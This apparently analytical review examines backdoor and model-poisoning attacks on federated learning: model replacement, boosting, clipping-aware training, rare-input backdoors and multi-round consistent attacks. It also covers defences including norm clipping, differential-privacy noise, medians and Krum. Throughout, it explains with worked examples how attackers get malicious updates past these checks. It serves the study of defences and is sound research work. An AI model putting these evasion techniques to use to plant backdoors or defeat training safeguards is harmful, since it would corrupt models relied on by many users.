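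Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is impractical in consortiums, but they don't test this. Members such as banks and hospitals have professionally maintained software, sign contracts with each other, and risk criminal liability if they cheat. An outsider would have to break into one of them and stay there for a long time. These barriers make an attack less likely, but boosting can plant a backdoor in one round, so a brief intrusion might be enough. Legal deterrence is also weaker if secure aggregation hides which member sent the malicious update.

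In 2026, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* called model replacement "less realistic in practical federated learning systems", on the grounds that it usually requires privileged access and precise control over aggregation. The paper cites Shejwalkar and colleagues for this judgement, but their experiments did not include backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker does not control aggregation and needs to know its effective weight only roughly, since the attack also worked with smaller boosts.

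The 2026 paper also warns that a backdoor from a single malicious client may fade through forgetting, which is a better reason for doubt in a large federation. Its experiments do not test this, because up to 30 per cent of the participating clients were malicious and the server selected 40 of 300 clients per round, so even a lone attacker would have been selected every seven or eight rounds on average.

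## Norm clipping and attacks that stay under the limit

A server can limit the effect of a malicious update without identifying it. Before averaging, it shrinks every update longer than some limit M to length M:

clipped update = update × min(1, M / length of the update)

If an update is shorter than M, the factor is 1 and the update is unchanged. If it is twice as long as M, the factor is a half, which halves its length but keeps its direction.

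After clipping, no update is longer than M, and the server multiplies each one by its effective weight, a. One client can therefore move the global model by at most a × M per round, however it trained and whatever boost factor it used. The limits of several malicious clients in the same round add up, but the clients reach the total only if their updates all point in the same direction.

In the ten-client example, suppose the server sets M = 0.1. No honest update is longer than 0.08, so clipping doesn't change any of them. The boosted update (3, −4) has length 5, so the server multiplies it by 0.02, which gives (0.06, −0.08). With a weight of 0.1, this shifts the global model by (0.006, −0.008). The shift has length 0.01, which is 2 per cent of what the attacker wanted.

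The boost factor no longer matters in this example. Even without a boost, the attacker's update has length 0.5, so the server shrinks it to the same (0.06, −0.08). The attacker can still replace the model in one round, but only with a backdoored model within a distance of a × M (0.01 here) from G.

### Clipping and rejecting

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues start from a simpler defence, in which the server ignores every update whose norm exceeds a threshold M. They assume a strong attacker who knows M and never exceeds it. Rejecting and clipping have the same result against that attacker, because neither affects an update with a norm of M or less.

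Rejection and clipping have different effects when an update is longer than the threshold M. Under rejection, an attacker who misjudges M has no influence that round, while clipping shortens the update to M and still includes it. Sun and colleagues mention that a server could choose the threshold at random, which would make misjudging it more likely. But rejection also discards long updates from honest clients with unusual data, whereas clipping preserves the direction of those updates and part of their influence.

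The server cannot always hide the limit M. In the form of private training that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested, the server sends M to all participants so they can clip their own updates. A malicious client can skip that step, so the defence works only if someone enforces the limit.

### A test on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on EMNIST digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person. The server selected 30 clients per round, so a client with an average amount of data had an effective weight of about 1/30. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Most tests targeted 30 people, with about 300 images in total. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, honest clients could hold the same images with correct labels.

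One attacker took part in every round. It trained within the limit and then boosted its update to length M, so the server did not need to shrink it. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2. Limits of 3, 5 and 10 allowed the attacker to move the model by 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round, respectively. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it.

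If clients are selected at random, one attacker per round on average means that 3.3 per cent of clients are malicious, or about 112 people in this federation. A lone attacker would be selected only about once in 113 rounds, so the limit of 3 worked against an attacker who took part far more often than a lone attacker would. When one attack took place every ten rounds, the backdoor was less successful, with or without a limit. Sun and colleagues conclude that attacks weaken once fewer than 1 per cent of clients are malicious.

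The backdoor was also harder to plant when it covered more people's handwriting. The researchers tested this with a norm limit of 10, varying the number of people from 10 to 50. With more people, the model has to misclassify more handwriting styles, and honest clients hold more correctly labelled examples of the same images.

These results are good evidence for clipping against the attacks of 2018 and 2019, but they come from one data set, and honest clients could correct the backdoor that was used. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack may not be the best possible within a limit, especially for an attacker who can plan over several rounds.

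### Adding noise

The server can also add random noise to the model after clipping. The combination comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of training depends very little on any one participant. Training is differentially private at the level of clients if, for every possible set of outcomes,

P(outcome with the client) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the client) + δ

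P is the probability over the randomness in training, and ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. Clipping limits how much the client can change the average, and the noise hides the remaining change.

This would also protect against a lone attacker, because "the model contains the backdoor" is one of the outcomes. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker could multiply the probability of that outcome by at most 2.7, for example from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee would not rule out a successful attack. The guarantee also weakens as more malicious clients cooperate.

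A strong differential privacy guarantee requires a lot of noise, which makes the model less accurate. Sun and colleagues therefore added much less, an approach they call weak differential privacy, and tested whether it stopped the backdoor. A clipping limit of 5 had failed on its own, but adding the noise reduced the attack's success without much harm to ordinary accuracy.

The paper leaves the amount of noise unclear, because it gives 0.025 as the variance in the text but as the standard deviation in a figure. A variance of 0.025 means a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is six times as much noise. Noise moves the model by about one standard deviation in any particular direction. If the server added it to the averaged update, the smaller standard deviation would be about a seventh of the 0.17 that the attacker could contribute per round, while the larger would be about equal to it.

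The noise probably harms the backdoor more than the ordinary task because the other 29 clients repair the damage to the ordinary task in every round. Only the attacker repairs the backdoor, and clipping limits how much the attacker can repair in each round.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping with added noise on the Reddit word predictor, with 1,000 participants in each round. The attack remained effective for some sentences if at least 5 per cent of the participants, or 50 clients, were malicious. Clipping limits each client separately, so 50 clients pushing in the same direction can move the model 50 times as far as one, and the result therefore doesn't show how well clipping stops a lone attacker.

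The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise. With a limit of 15, it still reached 25 per cent backdoor accuracy at a noise level of 0.1, but five of the ten backdoor sentences required models farther from G than that limit allowed. The low limits and high noise that made the attack ineffective also greatly reduced accuracy on the ordinary task.

This last result seems to contradict the test on digits, where a limit of 3 barely reduced accuracy. The word predictor is a larger model with a harder task, so its honest updates may need a higher limit. The researchers also kept the noise at 0.01 as they lowered the limit. Lower limits shrink the honest updates relative to the noise, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to the noise rather than the clipping.

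### Training inside the limit

An attacker who knows M can account for it during training, usually with projected gradient descent. The attacker takes ordinary training steps and, whenever the model has moved further than some radius r from G, pulls it back in a straight line toward G to distance r. This is the clipping rule with r in place of M. Sun and colleagues set r to M divided by the boost factor, so that the boosted update has length M.

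The server clips a finished update, whereas the attacker projects repeatedly and can keep training after each projection. This allows it to spend the limited distance on the parameters that matter most. Suppose the update is (x, y) and the adversarial loss is

(x − 3)² + 9(y − 1)²

The loss is 18 at (0, 0) and 0 at (3, 1), an update of length 3.2. With a limit of 1, the server clips (3, 1) to about (0.95, 0.32), where the loss is 8.4. Projected gradient descent instead finds the best update of length 1, about (0.69, 0.73), where the loss is 6.0. This update moves further in y than the clipped one because an error in y adds nine times as much loss as an equal error in x.

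The advantage depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss fell at a constant rate in one direction, both methods would give the same update.

### Returning for another turn

Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but the attacker may take part in many rounds. Over T such rounds, it can move the model by up to T × a × M if honest training undoes none of the change. In the ten-client example, an attacker who shifts the model by 0.01 per round would cover the full distance of 0.5 in 50 rounds.

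Honest training does usually undo some of it. If it removes a fraction q of the planted shift between the attacker's turns, the shift grows until each new contribution only replaces what honest training has removed. The largest shift that the attacker can maintain is then

a × M / q

With q = 0.1, this is 0.1, or a fifth of the goal, however long the attack lasts. With q = 0.02, it is 0.5, and the attacker eventually succeeds. If the attacker takes part less often, q is larger because honest clients have more time to remove its changes between turns. If they remove 2 per cent per round and the attacker returns only every tenth round, they remove about 18 per cent between turns, and the attacker can maintain only 11 per cent of its goal.

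Clipping is therefore most effective when honest training also works against the backdoor. This happened with the 7s in the EMNIST test because honest clients had correctly labelled copies. An attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that honest clients almost never have.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Rare inputs also help the attacker because they can require a shorter update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this by changing one word at a time in the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious" and boosting each update by 80. The table shows the update length that gave high backdoor accuracy.

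| Verb in the trigger | Word the attacker wants | Length of the update |
|---|---|---|
| is | palatable | 89.5 |
| is | delicious | 53.3 |
| looks | delicious | 45.7 |
| is | amazing | 37.3 |
| tastes | delicious | 26.7 |

Using the rarer verb "tastes" instead of "is" halved the update's length. "Tastes" appears about 11,000 times in the Reddit data, while "is" appears 8.6 million times. Ending with a common word also helped, and "amazing" is about a thousand times as frequent as "palatable".

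All five updates are longer than 15, so a server with that limit would shrink them all. Clipping would reduce the boost for "tastes delicious" from 80 to about 45, and would leave "is palatable" with a boost of about 13. In the original Reddit set-up, where a boost of about 104 would move the model all the way to the attacker's model, these reduced boosts would move it 43 and 13 per cent of the way, respectively.

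Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built their attack around rare inputs, which they call edge cases. Each edge case has a probability of at most p under the population's data, where p is small but not zero. They exclude zero because inputs entirely outside the data are easier to detect. The table shows their five tasks.

| Data | Clients | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
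|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST | 3,383 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment140 | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

The original data sets contain none of these examples, but users could easily supply them. A model without the backdoor would normally classify them correctly. Few users would encounter the backdoor's errors, though Wang and colleagues point out that the errors could mostly affect one small group, such as people who wear a certain kind of clothing or have unusual handwriting.

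The experiments used a clipping limit of 2 for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST and 1.5 for the tweets, with one attack every ten rounds. An attacker who used projected gradient descent, with or without boosting, planted the backdoor despite the clipping.

An attacker who only poisoned its data also succeeded. Clipping slowed this attack but did not stop it, probably because the backdoor accumulated in small parts over many turns. In the 2018 results, poisoned data had little effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare inputs and to how many of them the attacker used in training.

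The experiments let the attacker participate more often than one client usually would. On CIFAR-10, where the server selected 10 of 200 clients per round, one attack every ten rounds is the rate expected from two malicious clients. The same rate would take about 11 malicious clients on EMNIST and 19 on the tweets. The global models were also partly trained before the attacks began, with 78 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

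Wang and colleagues also varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to one round in a hundred. In a separate test, the server selected clients at random, and between 0.5 and 5 per cent of them were malicious. When attacks were less frequent, the backdoor took longer to appear, but it still appeared with enough training. In a federation of 200 clients, 0.5 per cent is a single client, so the lower end of this range is realistic for a lone attacker. But a lone attacker in the 2018 Reddit experiment would wait far longer between selections than any interval Wang and colleagues tested.

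Giving honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare inputs weakened the attack on all five tasks. The attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the copies.

A wider image network was easier to attack than a narrow one, and a text model with more parameters was easier to attack than one with fewer. The smaller networks, however, were less accurate on the ordinary task.

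Noise could stop the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered the model's overall accuracy. As the noise increased, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than accuracy on other pictures, probably because few clients train on those planes and so few can correct the errors the noise causes.

### Why a backdoored model may be nearby

Clipping can prevent a backdoor in one round only if the distance from G to every backdoored model is greater than a × M. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about this distance that links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make an unmodified model misclassify them.

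The theorem concerns networks of fully connected layers that replace negative values with zero and whose weights are not too large. Suppose an attacker has r target inputs and could make the current model give the wrong answer on each by changing the input by less than ε. Then, under a condition on the network's internal values, changing the weights of one layer is enough to produce the same wrong answers on the unchanged inputs. The model's answers on a given set of ordinary inputs remain the same. The change to the weights has a size of at most

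ε × √r / ρ

The number ρ measures how distinct the examples' input values are at that layer. It is small if one example's values are almost a combination of the others'.

The proof works by finding a change to the weights that has no effect on ordinary inputs but has the same effect on the target inputs as small changes to those inputs would have had. Suppose a neuron with two weights receives an ordinary input as (1, 0) and a target input as (0.6, 0.8), and the attacker wants to raise its output on the target by 0.2. The first weight has to stay the same because changing it would affect the output on the ordinary input. The attacker can instead raise the second weight by 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the target were more like the ordinary input, for instance (0.96, 0.28), the second weight would have to rise by 0.71.

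Targeting rare inputs therefore helps the attacker because it requires a smaller change, which fits more easily within the limit, and because honest training is less likely to undo that change. In the example, gradient descent on the ordinary input changes only the first weight.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending a model against backdoors is at least as hard as defending it against adversarial examples, which nobody has fully done. The theorem is weaker evidence against clipping than this suggests, because it shows only that a backdoored model exists within a certain distance, and that distance may be much larger than a × M.

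The theorem also requires the layer's input values for all the examples, ordinary and targeted, to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A layer with 512 inputs, such as the last one in the paper's CIFAR-10 network, can satisfy this for at most 512 examples, far fewer than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The theorem does not cover ordinary inputs outside the chosen set.

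### A single client in 2025

In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one malicious client can plant a backdoor despite clipping and other defences. The server selected ten of the 100 clients at random each round, so the attacker could expect to be selected about five times during the 50-round attack. The attacker did not know which defence the server used.

The attacker poisoned its data with a small pattern in the corner of the image. It adjusted this pattern until the pattern worked on several simulated versions of the model, each trained slightly differently to imitate the variety among honest clients. The attacker then trained on the marked images and sent its update. Most of the optimisation went into the pattern rather than the update.

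The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack. A3FL is an earlier attack that also optimises its pattern, and Neurotoxin is the 2022 attack designed to make backdoors last.

| Attack | Malicious clients | No clipping | M = 1.0 | M = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 64% | 3% | 0.5% |
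| A3FL | 1 | 99% | 99% | 24% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

A clipping limit of 1.0 made no difference to the attacks with optimised patterns. Combining that limit with weak noise did not stop DOPA either. A limit of 0.1 greatly weakened A3FL with one client but not DOPA.

However, some of DOPA's success does not come from the malicious update. Qin and colleagues tried one of their patterns on a CIFAR-10 model that had never received an update from the attacker, and it caused the error the attacker wanted 50 per cent of the time. Such a pattern is partly an adversarial example, which no check on updates can prevent.

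This probably explains much of the success at M = 0.1. With an average weight of 0.1 and five turns, the attacker could move the model by only about 0.05 in total. But a small change is enough when the pattern already fools the model half the time, which is broadly consistent with the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

A second test used Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs with more varied content. The attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time under norm clipping, but less than 1 per cent of the time when the server used Krum. The pattern therefore probably did little by itself, and the update clearly contributed to the attack's success under norm clipping.

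The starting point favoured the attacker, since the model had already finished training on clean data. With M = 0.1, all ten clients together could move it by at most 0.1 per round, which limited the honest clients' ability to remove the backdoor as well as the attacker's ability to plant it. Starting from a trained model also hid a drawback of such a low limit, because a new model would have had to learn its ordinary task at the same slow pace. Every experiment used the same random seed, so the results do not show how much the outcome depends on when the server selected the attacker.

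Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that such patterns are unlikely to appear naturally, unlike the Southwest planes.

### Choosing the limit

The limits in these experiments range from 0.1 to 15. The length of an update depends on the number of parameters, the learning rate and the amount of training, so a limit chosen for one model may be useless for another. Even within EMNIST digits, Sun and colleagues found a limit of 3 sufficient against their attack, but Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor on rarer digits under a limit of 2.

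Honest clients in the same federation also send updates of different lengths. When Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly, clients with more data generally sent longer updates in the first round. A tight limit therefore reduces the influence of the clients with the most to contribute. If M is 2, clipping halves the effect of an update of length 4.

A fixed limit is also hard to set because honest updates may become shorter as training converges. Suppose their length is 2 at first and 0.2 near the end. With a limit of M = 3, an attacker can send an update 1.5 times as long as an honest one early on, but 15 times as long near the end, when a newly inserted backdoor lasts longest. A limit of 0.3 would keep the attacker to 1.5 times the honest length near the end, but it would shrink early honest updates to 15 per cent of their length.

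The server could compensate for a low limit by raising its learning rate, but this would increase every client's effective weight, including the attacker's, so a × M would rise again. A lower limit reduces the attacker's relative influence only if it shortens the malicious update more than the honest ones.

The server can also set a new limit each round from the updates it receives. The median length is a simple choice, because a few very long updates hardly change it, but using it clips about half of the clients' updates every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rejected this limit because it greatly reduced the model's accuracy. FLAME also adapts its limit to the current round, as part of a combined defence. Sun and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise, and describe learning them automatically as an open problem.

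### Pushing in the same direction every round

Small changes can still accumulate when the clipping limit is based on the length of the honest updates. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, tested clipping with the limit M set each round to the average length of the honest updates. This favours the defence, since a real server does not know which updates are honest.

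PoisonedFL is an untargeted attack that tries to ruin the whole model. The malicious clients choose a random direction for each parameter, up or down, and keep to it in every round. Earlier attacks often reversed direction. In one test, MPAF reversed the direction of more than 35 per cent of the parameters from one round to the next, so its later updates partly cancelled its earlier ones.

The difference between consistent and random shifts grows with the number of rounds. If an attacker shifts the model by a distance s in each of T rounds, always in the same direction, the total shift is T × s. If the directions are random and independent, the total is only about √T × s. After 6,000 rounds, consistent shifts have moved the model about 77 times as far as random ones.

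The table shows the share of test inputs that the model misclassified under this form of clipping. The third column gives the best result among seven earlier attacks, some of which had access to all honest updates.

| Data | No attack | Best earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2% | 31% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16% | 44% | 86% |
| Purchase | 8% | 26% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 90% | 90% |
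| FEMNIST | 26% | 96% | 96% |

Random guessing on data with ten classes would give an error of 90 per cent. Clipping therefore failed almost completely on most of these tasks, although it limited every update to an ordinary length. Under clipping, the attack worked about as well when the malicious clients multiplied their updates by a huge number, because the server shrank those updates back to the permitted length without changing their direction.

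These results depend on having many malicious clients. The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected 10 per cent of all clients each round. Xie and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. Simulating clients is easy if anyone can join, but it would not work where the operator checks that each participant is a real device or institution. On CIFAR-10, 60 fake clients, equal to 5 per cent of the number of genuine ones, were enough to defeat clipping.

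A lone attacker in the same federation would have far less influence. The 240 fake clients make up a sixth of the participants, so over 6,000 rounds they can move the model by up to 1,000 times M if M stays constant. A single malicious client would be selected about 600 times, with a weight of 1/120 each time, so it could move the model by at most 5 times M. That is probably too little to ruin a model while more than a hundred honest clients correct it every round. It could still be enough to add a backdoor on a rare input, if a backdoored model is close to the current one and honest clients have no examples that would correct it.

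## Medians, trimmed means and Krum in place of the average

Norm clipping shortens long updates but still averages them. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that gives an outlying update little or no influence, however long it is. Researchers proposed several such rules in 2017 and 2018 for distributed systems in which some machines crash, malfunction or send updates meant to ruin the training. The basic idea is older, since statisticians have long had to estimate averages from data with a few extreme values.

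### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even. For the trimmed mean, it discards a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

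trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) × n)

With n clients, the trimmed mean discards the βn highest and βn lowest values and averages the rest, where β is less than 1/2. With ten clients and β = 0.1, the server discards the highest and lowest values and averages the other eight. With β = 0.4, only the middle two remain, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

In the ten-client example, the attacker boosts its update by a factor of ten and sends (3, −4). The honest first coordinates run from −0.02 to 0.06, so the attacker's 3 is the highest. The middle two values are 0.02 and 0.03, so the median is 0.025. The attacker's −4 is the lowest second coordinate. The middle two values there are 0 and 0.01, so the median is 0.005. The model moves by (0.025, 0.005). Trimming one value at each end gives the same result here because the honest values are evenly spaced.

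The boost makes no difference. The attacker would send (0.3, −0.4) without it and (300, −400) with a factor of 1,000. Either way, its first coordinate is the highest and its second the lowest, and only that order affects the result under either rule.

The attacker still has a little influence. The honest clients alone would have moved the model by (0.02, 0.01) under either rule, so the attacker has shifted the result by (0.005, −0.005), a distance of 0.007. Averaging with a clipping limit of 0.1 allowed a shift of 0.01, not much more. An attacker who took part in every round would need about 70 rounds to cover the full distance of 0.5, if honest training did not reverse any of the shift.

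The median tolerates malicious clients as long as they make up less than half of the total, so up to four out of ten. When most values are honest, the middle of the list lies within the honest range. The trimmed mean tolerates only as many malicious clients as the number of values it discards at each end. If two of the ten clients sent (3, −4) and the server trimmed one value at each end, one 3 would remain among the eight values left in the first coordinate and add 0.375 to their average.

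### The geometric median

The ordinary average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the updates. Squaring gives a distant update a strong pull. The geometric median uses the distances themselves:

geometric median = the vector v for which ‖v − update_1‖ + … + ‖v − update_n‖ is smallest

Moving v a short way straight towards an update reduces its distance to that update by the same amount whether the update is near or far, so each client pulls on v equally hard. In the example, the attacker pulls v towards (3, −4) with the strength of one client, and the nine honest clients keep it near their own updates.

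In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) prove that the geometric median tolerates as many malicious clients as the coordinate-wise median, under conditions on how much honest gradients vary. The geometric median has no exact formula, so the server has to approximate it step by step.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum selects a single update and uses it as the whole change for the round. Blanchard and colleagues named the method after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

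"Machine Learning with Adversaries", the paper that introduced Krum, first considers choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one malicious client but not two. One of them can send an enormous vector, which drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other then sends that average, which has the smallest total squared distance, and the server selects it.

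Krum avoids this by ignoring the most distant updates. The server decides how many malicious clients, f, it wants to withstand, and scores each update by its nearest neighbours:

score_i = sum of ‖update_i − update_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates j nearest to update i

Krum selects the update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. Ten clients can therefore include up to three malicious ones, and tolerating one requires at least five clients.

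With ten clients and f = 1, the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. Any two honest updates in the example are at most 0.12 apart, so every honest score is below 0.11. The boosted update is about 5 away from all of them and scores about 175. The malicious update would score more than 1.3 even without the boost, so Krum, which selects the update with the lowest score, selects an honest one in both cases.

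Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, whereas Multi-Krum averages m selected updates. In the original version, the server runs Krum, removes the selected update from the list and repeats this until it has m updates, which is safe as long as n − m > 2f + 2. Later papers, such as *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), usually define a simpler version in which the server computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues had suggested this version, which needs less computation, but left open whether their guarantee applies to it.

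The table compares the rules for an attacker who sends (3, −4).

| Rule | Global model moves by | Malicious clients tolerated among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.318, −0.391) | 0 |
| Median | (0.025, 0.005) | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, one value at each end | (0.025, 0.005) | 1 |
| Geometric median | A point near the honest updates | 4 |
| Krum | One honest client's update | 3 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | The average of five honest updates | 1 |

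Krum and Multi-Krum require the server to know the maximum number of malicious clients in advance, as *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out. The trimmed mean needs a similar guess for β, but the median does not. Krum also takes more computation because the server compares every pair of updates. Ten clients require 45 comparisons and a thousand require almost 500,000, each over all the model's parameters.

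### How Krum can help an attacker

Medians, trimmed means and Krum remove the advantage of sending a large update. An attacker can instead send one close to the honest updates, which can be more effective under Krum than under averaging.

Suppose every honest update is the sum of a common part g and an individual part of length s, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. The squared distance between two honest updates is 2s². The attacker sends only g plus a malicious part of length v, which is also at right angles to the other parts. The squared distance from this malicious update to each honest update is s² + v². If v is less than s, this is less than 2s², and Krum selects the malicious update.

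With s = 10 and v = 3, honest updates are 14.1 apart, but the malicious update is only 10.4 from each. If the attacker instead copied a complete honest update and added the same malicious part, the result would be 14.5 from each, and Krum would select an honest update. To be selected, a malicious update therefore has to look more typical than any honest update, rather than just resemble one.

If Krum selects the malicious update, the global model moves by the full malicious part, because Krum doesn't average it with other updates. In this simplified picture, one client can move the model by up to s in a direction it chooses. Under plain averaging with ten clients and a clipping limit of s, it could move the model by only s/10. With Multi-Krum, the server averages the malicious update with m − 1 others, so the attacker has to boost by m and keep the boosted part shorter than s.

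The attacker does not know g exactly, but this matters less as training converges, because g shrinks towards zero. The attacker then needs only a backdoored model close to the current global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this in a single round with 1,000 participants and found that Krum was likely to select the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of them. Their attacker submitted the same model from every client it controlled. Identical copies lower each other's scores, so a lone attacker's model would be somewhat less likely to be selected.

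### Tests with one malicious client

Bhagoji and colleagues tested Krum and the median with ten clients, one of them malicious. Against Krum, the attacker used a boost factor of 2 instead of 10, because Krum does not dilute the update by averaging. With alternating minimisation, which restores performance on the ordinary task after each malicious step, Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, compared with the four expected from random selection. The global model learned the attacker's wrong answer and still performed well on the ordinary task.

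Krum selected the update from the basic attack, which trains only on the mislabelled picture of a sandal, even more often, in 34 of 40 rounds. This is probably because the update was sparse and its entries small, which put it near the centre of the honest updates. However, the global model's ordinary accuracy became extremely low, because in most rounds its only update came from a client training on that one picture.

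The results were reversed against the median, where the basic attack worked without any boost and alternating minimisation failed. Under the basic attack, the global model's confidence in the wrong answer was close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The model also learned its ordinary task, which Bhagoji and colleagues attribute to the median's use of information from all the clients.

The paper does not explain why alternating minimisation, the more elaborate attack, did worse, but the reason may be how each attack spreads its change across the parameters. The median lets one client shift each parameter slightly, so an attacker who shifts very many parameters in the right direction can have a large combined effect. Alternating minimisation makes most of the update resemble an honest one, which may concentrate the malicious part in large changes to fewer parameters, and the median removes such changes.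 If nine clients send (0.4, 0) and the attacker sends (0.4, 3), the average is (0.4, 0.3), but the median is (0.4, 0).

Wang and colleagues also tested their rare-input backdoors against Krum, Multi-Krum and a form of the geometric median. When the attacker only poisoned its data, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the CIFAR-10 backdoor on Southwest Airlines planes, but the geometric median did not. When the attacker also limited the length of its update during training, the backdoor got past all three rules.

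Krum strengthened this attack, since it could select the backdoored update and discard the honest ones. When the data were tweets instead of pictures, poisoned data alone got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. Wang and colleagues suggest that the malicious update was long enough for Krum to reject, but not for Multi-Krum, which accepts several updates per round.

### What the guarantees promise

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum is "Byzantine-resilient", but the proof concerns the overall loss, so it does not exclude these results. Let g now be the true gradient, the direction that unlimited honest data would give. Byzantine resilience requires that the rule's expected output have a dot product with g of at least some fixed positive fraction of ‖g‖², and that the variability of its output stay within limits set by that of honest gradients. On average, each step then reduces the overall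 loss.

A malicious component at right angles to g does not change an update's dot product with g. Suppose g is (0.4, 0). An honest update equal to g and an attacker's update of (0.4, 0.3) both have a dot product of 0.16 with g. The attacker's update therefore satisfies the dot-product condition as well as the honest one does, even if the second parameter controls the wrong answer.

The proof concludes that training reaches a region where the ordinary loss is almost flat, but a model there can still have a backdoor. If the model gives the correct label for one sandal image a probability of only 0.01, the loss on that image is 4.6, but this adds less than 0.0001 to the average over 60,000 training images. Bhagoji and colleagues explain their results by the attacker's different goal, since the guarantees are meant to stop attackers who want a model that performs badly.

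The guarantee also weakens towards the end of training. It requires the true gradient to be longer than a certain multiple of the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. This multiple depends on n and f, and for Krum with one malicious client among ten it is 4.8. In the proofs by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, it is 3 for the coordinate-wise median and 6.75 for the geometric median. The true gradient shrinks as the model converges, but the differences between clients remain, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that malicious machines can then exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice.

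Yin and colleagues give a more precise guarantee, a bound on how far the learned parameters can be from the best ones. For strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, the trimmed mean's error is at most of the order of

α/√k + 1/√(kn)

where α is the fraction of malicious clients and k is the number of examples per client. The bound leaves out constant factors and the number of parameters. The first term comes from the attack, and the second is the error that remains even when everyone is honest, because the data are limited. No rule can do better in general. The median has an additional term, 1/k, which is small when clients have many examples.

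For a lone attacker, α is 1/n, so the first term is 1/√n times the second, or about a third as large with ten clients and a tenth as large with 100. By this measure, one attacker adds less error than the limited amount of data does. But a model with a small parameter error can still have a backdoor, because a backdoored model may be very close to the best one.

The guarantee is weaker for large networks because they have more parameters. A shift of 0.005 in every parameter has a length of 0.007 with two parameters and 5 with a million. Honest updates also become longer, so the attacker gains less than these lengths suggest. With the same spread of values as in the ten-client example, a typical honest update would be about 26 from the average.

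*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the median and trimmed mean as simple and fast, with good performance when there are few parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that their worst-case error can be √d times the best possible error, where d is the number of parameters, if the only assumption is that honest gradients vary by a limited amount in any direction. For the 2018 image classifier, which has 2.7 million parameters, that factor is about 1,600. The 2022 paper proposes other estimators that avoid it.

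All these proofs also assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that this assumption contradicts the purpose of federated learning. The conditions on the loss generally don't hold for neural networks either, so the evidence for neural networks has to come from experiments.

### The cost to honest clients

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their Reddit word predictor with no attacker present, using the median instead of the average to combine updates. It predicted 16.2 per cent of words correctly, compared with 19.3 per cent under averaging, so the median reduced accuracy by about a sixth.

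The word embeddings probably explain some of this loss, since a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If more than half of the selected clients have not used a word, most of the updates to its embedding are zero, and so is the median. The model then learns nothing about that word in that round, however useful the other clients' examples are. This would also stop an attacker from changing the embedding of a rare word.

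Krum also creates a privacy risk. It makes one client's update the new global model and sends it to everyone, and recipients may be able to reconstruct part of that client's data.

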